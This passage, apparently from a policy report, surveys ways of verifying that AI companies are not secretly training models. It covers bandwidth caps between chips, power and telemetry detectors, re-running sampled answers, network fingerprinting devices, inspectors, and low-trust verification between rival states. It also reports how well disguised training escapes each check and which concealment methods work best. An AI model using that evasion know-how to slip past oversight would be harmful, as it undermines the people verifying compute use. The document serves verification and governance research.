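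At registered sites, inspectors could limit traffic between groups of chips that are each large enough to hold a copy of the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on two servers with two Nvidia chips each. Training sent one to three gigabytes a second between the servers, while serving text averaged about ten kilobytes a second. They propose a limit of one megabyte a second, which would prevent ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time.

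Generating images came closest to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second. Video stayed lower because each clip took longer to compute. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method designed to communicate rarely. It cut traffic about a hundredfold, but they judge that the limit still worked. Better methods of this kind are the main long-term threat to using such a limit.

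A text-only service could run under a lower bandwidth limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests 100 kilobytes a second for each rack of about 100 chips, based on Google's output of 480 trillion tokens a month from the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. Spread evenly, that output is about 6,200 tokens a second per rack, or 12 kilobytes. The real margin below the limit would be smaller, because Google uses many of its chips for other work, so those serving text must be busier than average.

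*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from Lucid Computing, a company in this business, proposes adding a device that sends each request to a randomly chosen group of chips. This would make it harder for separate groups to cooperate on training. The device would not record what customers ask.

### Recognising training from power and other readings

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second on nine types of chip, which doesn't measurably slow the chips, and trained a program to recognise training. The program was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. For the hardest kinds of disguised training, which it had not seen before, its detection rate was between 43% and 87%.

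A false-alarm rate of 3% is a problem if training is rare. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 samples of its customers' work, and 100 of them are training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. The company could reduce false alarms by watching each job for longer or requiring stronger evidence, but it might then miss some training.

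A cloud company controls the software that collects these readings, so it can use them to monitor its customers, but a regulator monitoring the company can't simply trust them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single chip. They distinguished training, serving and unrelated work with 97% accuracy across 17 language models. They also tried several ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They detected the hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time when they also looked for the dip in current at each weight update.

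A sensor can also check for any activity that differs from the declared work, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded one chip's supply current while it was serving a model or idle, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the model had only 168 million weights, and the chip was idle for most of those hours. The check can also fail without warning if the reference recording is incomplete or corrupt. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training.

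At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Measuring the whole building's power would avoid this. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the rhythm of training. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. Against the strongest concealment the researchers found, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small experiments, training with this concealment needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm, and nobody has yet repeated the test in a real data centre.

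Power is a much worse guide to the amount of hidden work than to its type, because the energy an operation needs varies with the numbers involved and how precisely the chip stores them. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power meter on Nvidia A100 chips would fail to rule out. It was 116% of the machine's capacity in the worst case and 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured for the declared type of operation, and hidden work might use a faster one.

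### Re-running a sample of answers

To show that its chips were serving customers, a company could record each request, its answer and the random numbers that influenced the choice of words. An inspector would then run a random sample of the requests through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. They won't match perfectly, because of small rounding differences between machines. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 98% of tokens matched in tests, and that 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether the provider had used a cheaper, less precise version of the model.

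Checking an answer typically takes a fifth to a third of the computing time needed to produce it, because the inspector already has all the tokens and can process them together. Checking 1% of answers would therefore add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the serving bill. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the inspector must choose tokens by exactly the same procedure as the company, including any time-saving shortcuts.

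A match shows that the declared model could produce this answer from this request, but the chips may also have done other work. The inspector therefore also has to compare the computing time the logged answers needed with the time the company's chips had available. A large gap would need an explanation.

Re-running could also expose some RL that a company had declared as serving. RL keeps changing the weights, so new answers would gradually stop matching the frozen model. But a small update might be harder to notice than a switch to a less precise model. Synthetic data generated by the frozen model would still match, because it comes from the same calculation as a customer's answer.

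*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that could help with this last problem. They would be attached to every cable into the data centre and compute a short fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves. The company would keep the data, but couldn't alter it later without changing the fingerprint. An auditor could then check whether logged answers had left the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

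In principle, a company could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, but this is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

### Chips that report on themselves, and people who report on companies

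Secure reporting by the chips would make many outside sensors unnecessary. Rahman and Tajdari say this requires readings that the operator can't alter, signed messages, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say this kind of monitoring software, with protected access to the readings, does not exist yet.

Human sources can report things that no sensor measures, such as whether an agent is answering a customer or designing the next model. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and five include whistleblower protection. The chance that human sources will reveal a violation is hard to estimate in advance, and it is probably lower at small secret sites, which employ fewer people.

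Recruiting inspectors would also be hard. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It adds that an AI inspectorate would have to keep updating its methods because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### What a cooperative company could prove and what a rival state would demand

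*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short United Nations policy brief, lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or soon. That is reasonable for a company that wants to cooperate. To support a claim that it had paused training, such a company could give an auditor its list of chips, readings from their sensors and network records. The auditor could also re-run a sample of answers on the company's premises, so the weights would not have to leave. Such an audit would have been useful during OpenAI's pauses in 2026. But the auditor would have to trust that the list was complete and the readings were genuine.

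A rival state would not accept those assumptions. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya designs a system for two governments that each expect the other to cheat and steal secrets. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Devices on the network cables record fingerprints of the traffic, and the operator later submits randomly chosen records to a sealed computer that reports only whether they comply. Guards, cameras and inspections protect the equipment. Cankaya wants to add all this to existing data centres for less than 10% of the cost of their hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

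No one has yet built the whole system. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open engineering questions, including whether devices can copy the light signals in the fastest cables without weakening them too much, and whether manufacturers could make enough of the devices. He suggests starting with a pilot that covers only serving. That would suit a complete training freeze, but an agreement that allowed small training runs would also need a way to verify them.

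Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. If they had a 5% chance of detecting a secret training run each week, the chance of catching it would reach 64% after 20 weeks and 93% after a year. This assumes that the weekly chances are independent, but a method of concealment that worked once might keep working.

The two governments would also have to decide what an alarm means, because faulty equipment can produce the same mismatch as cheating. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, and that deterrence would weaken if an operator could blame every violation on faulty equipment. The governments would need to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm and how much the operator must reveal at each stage.
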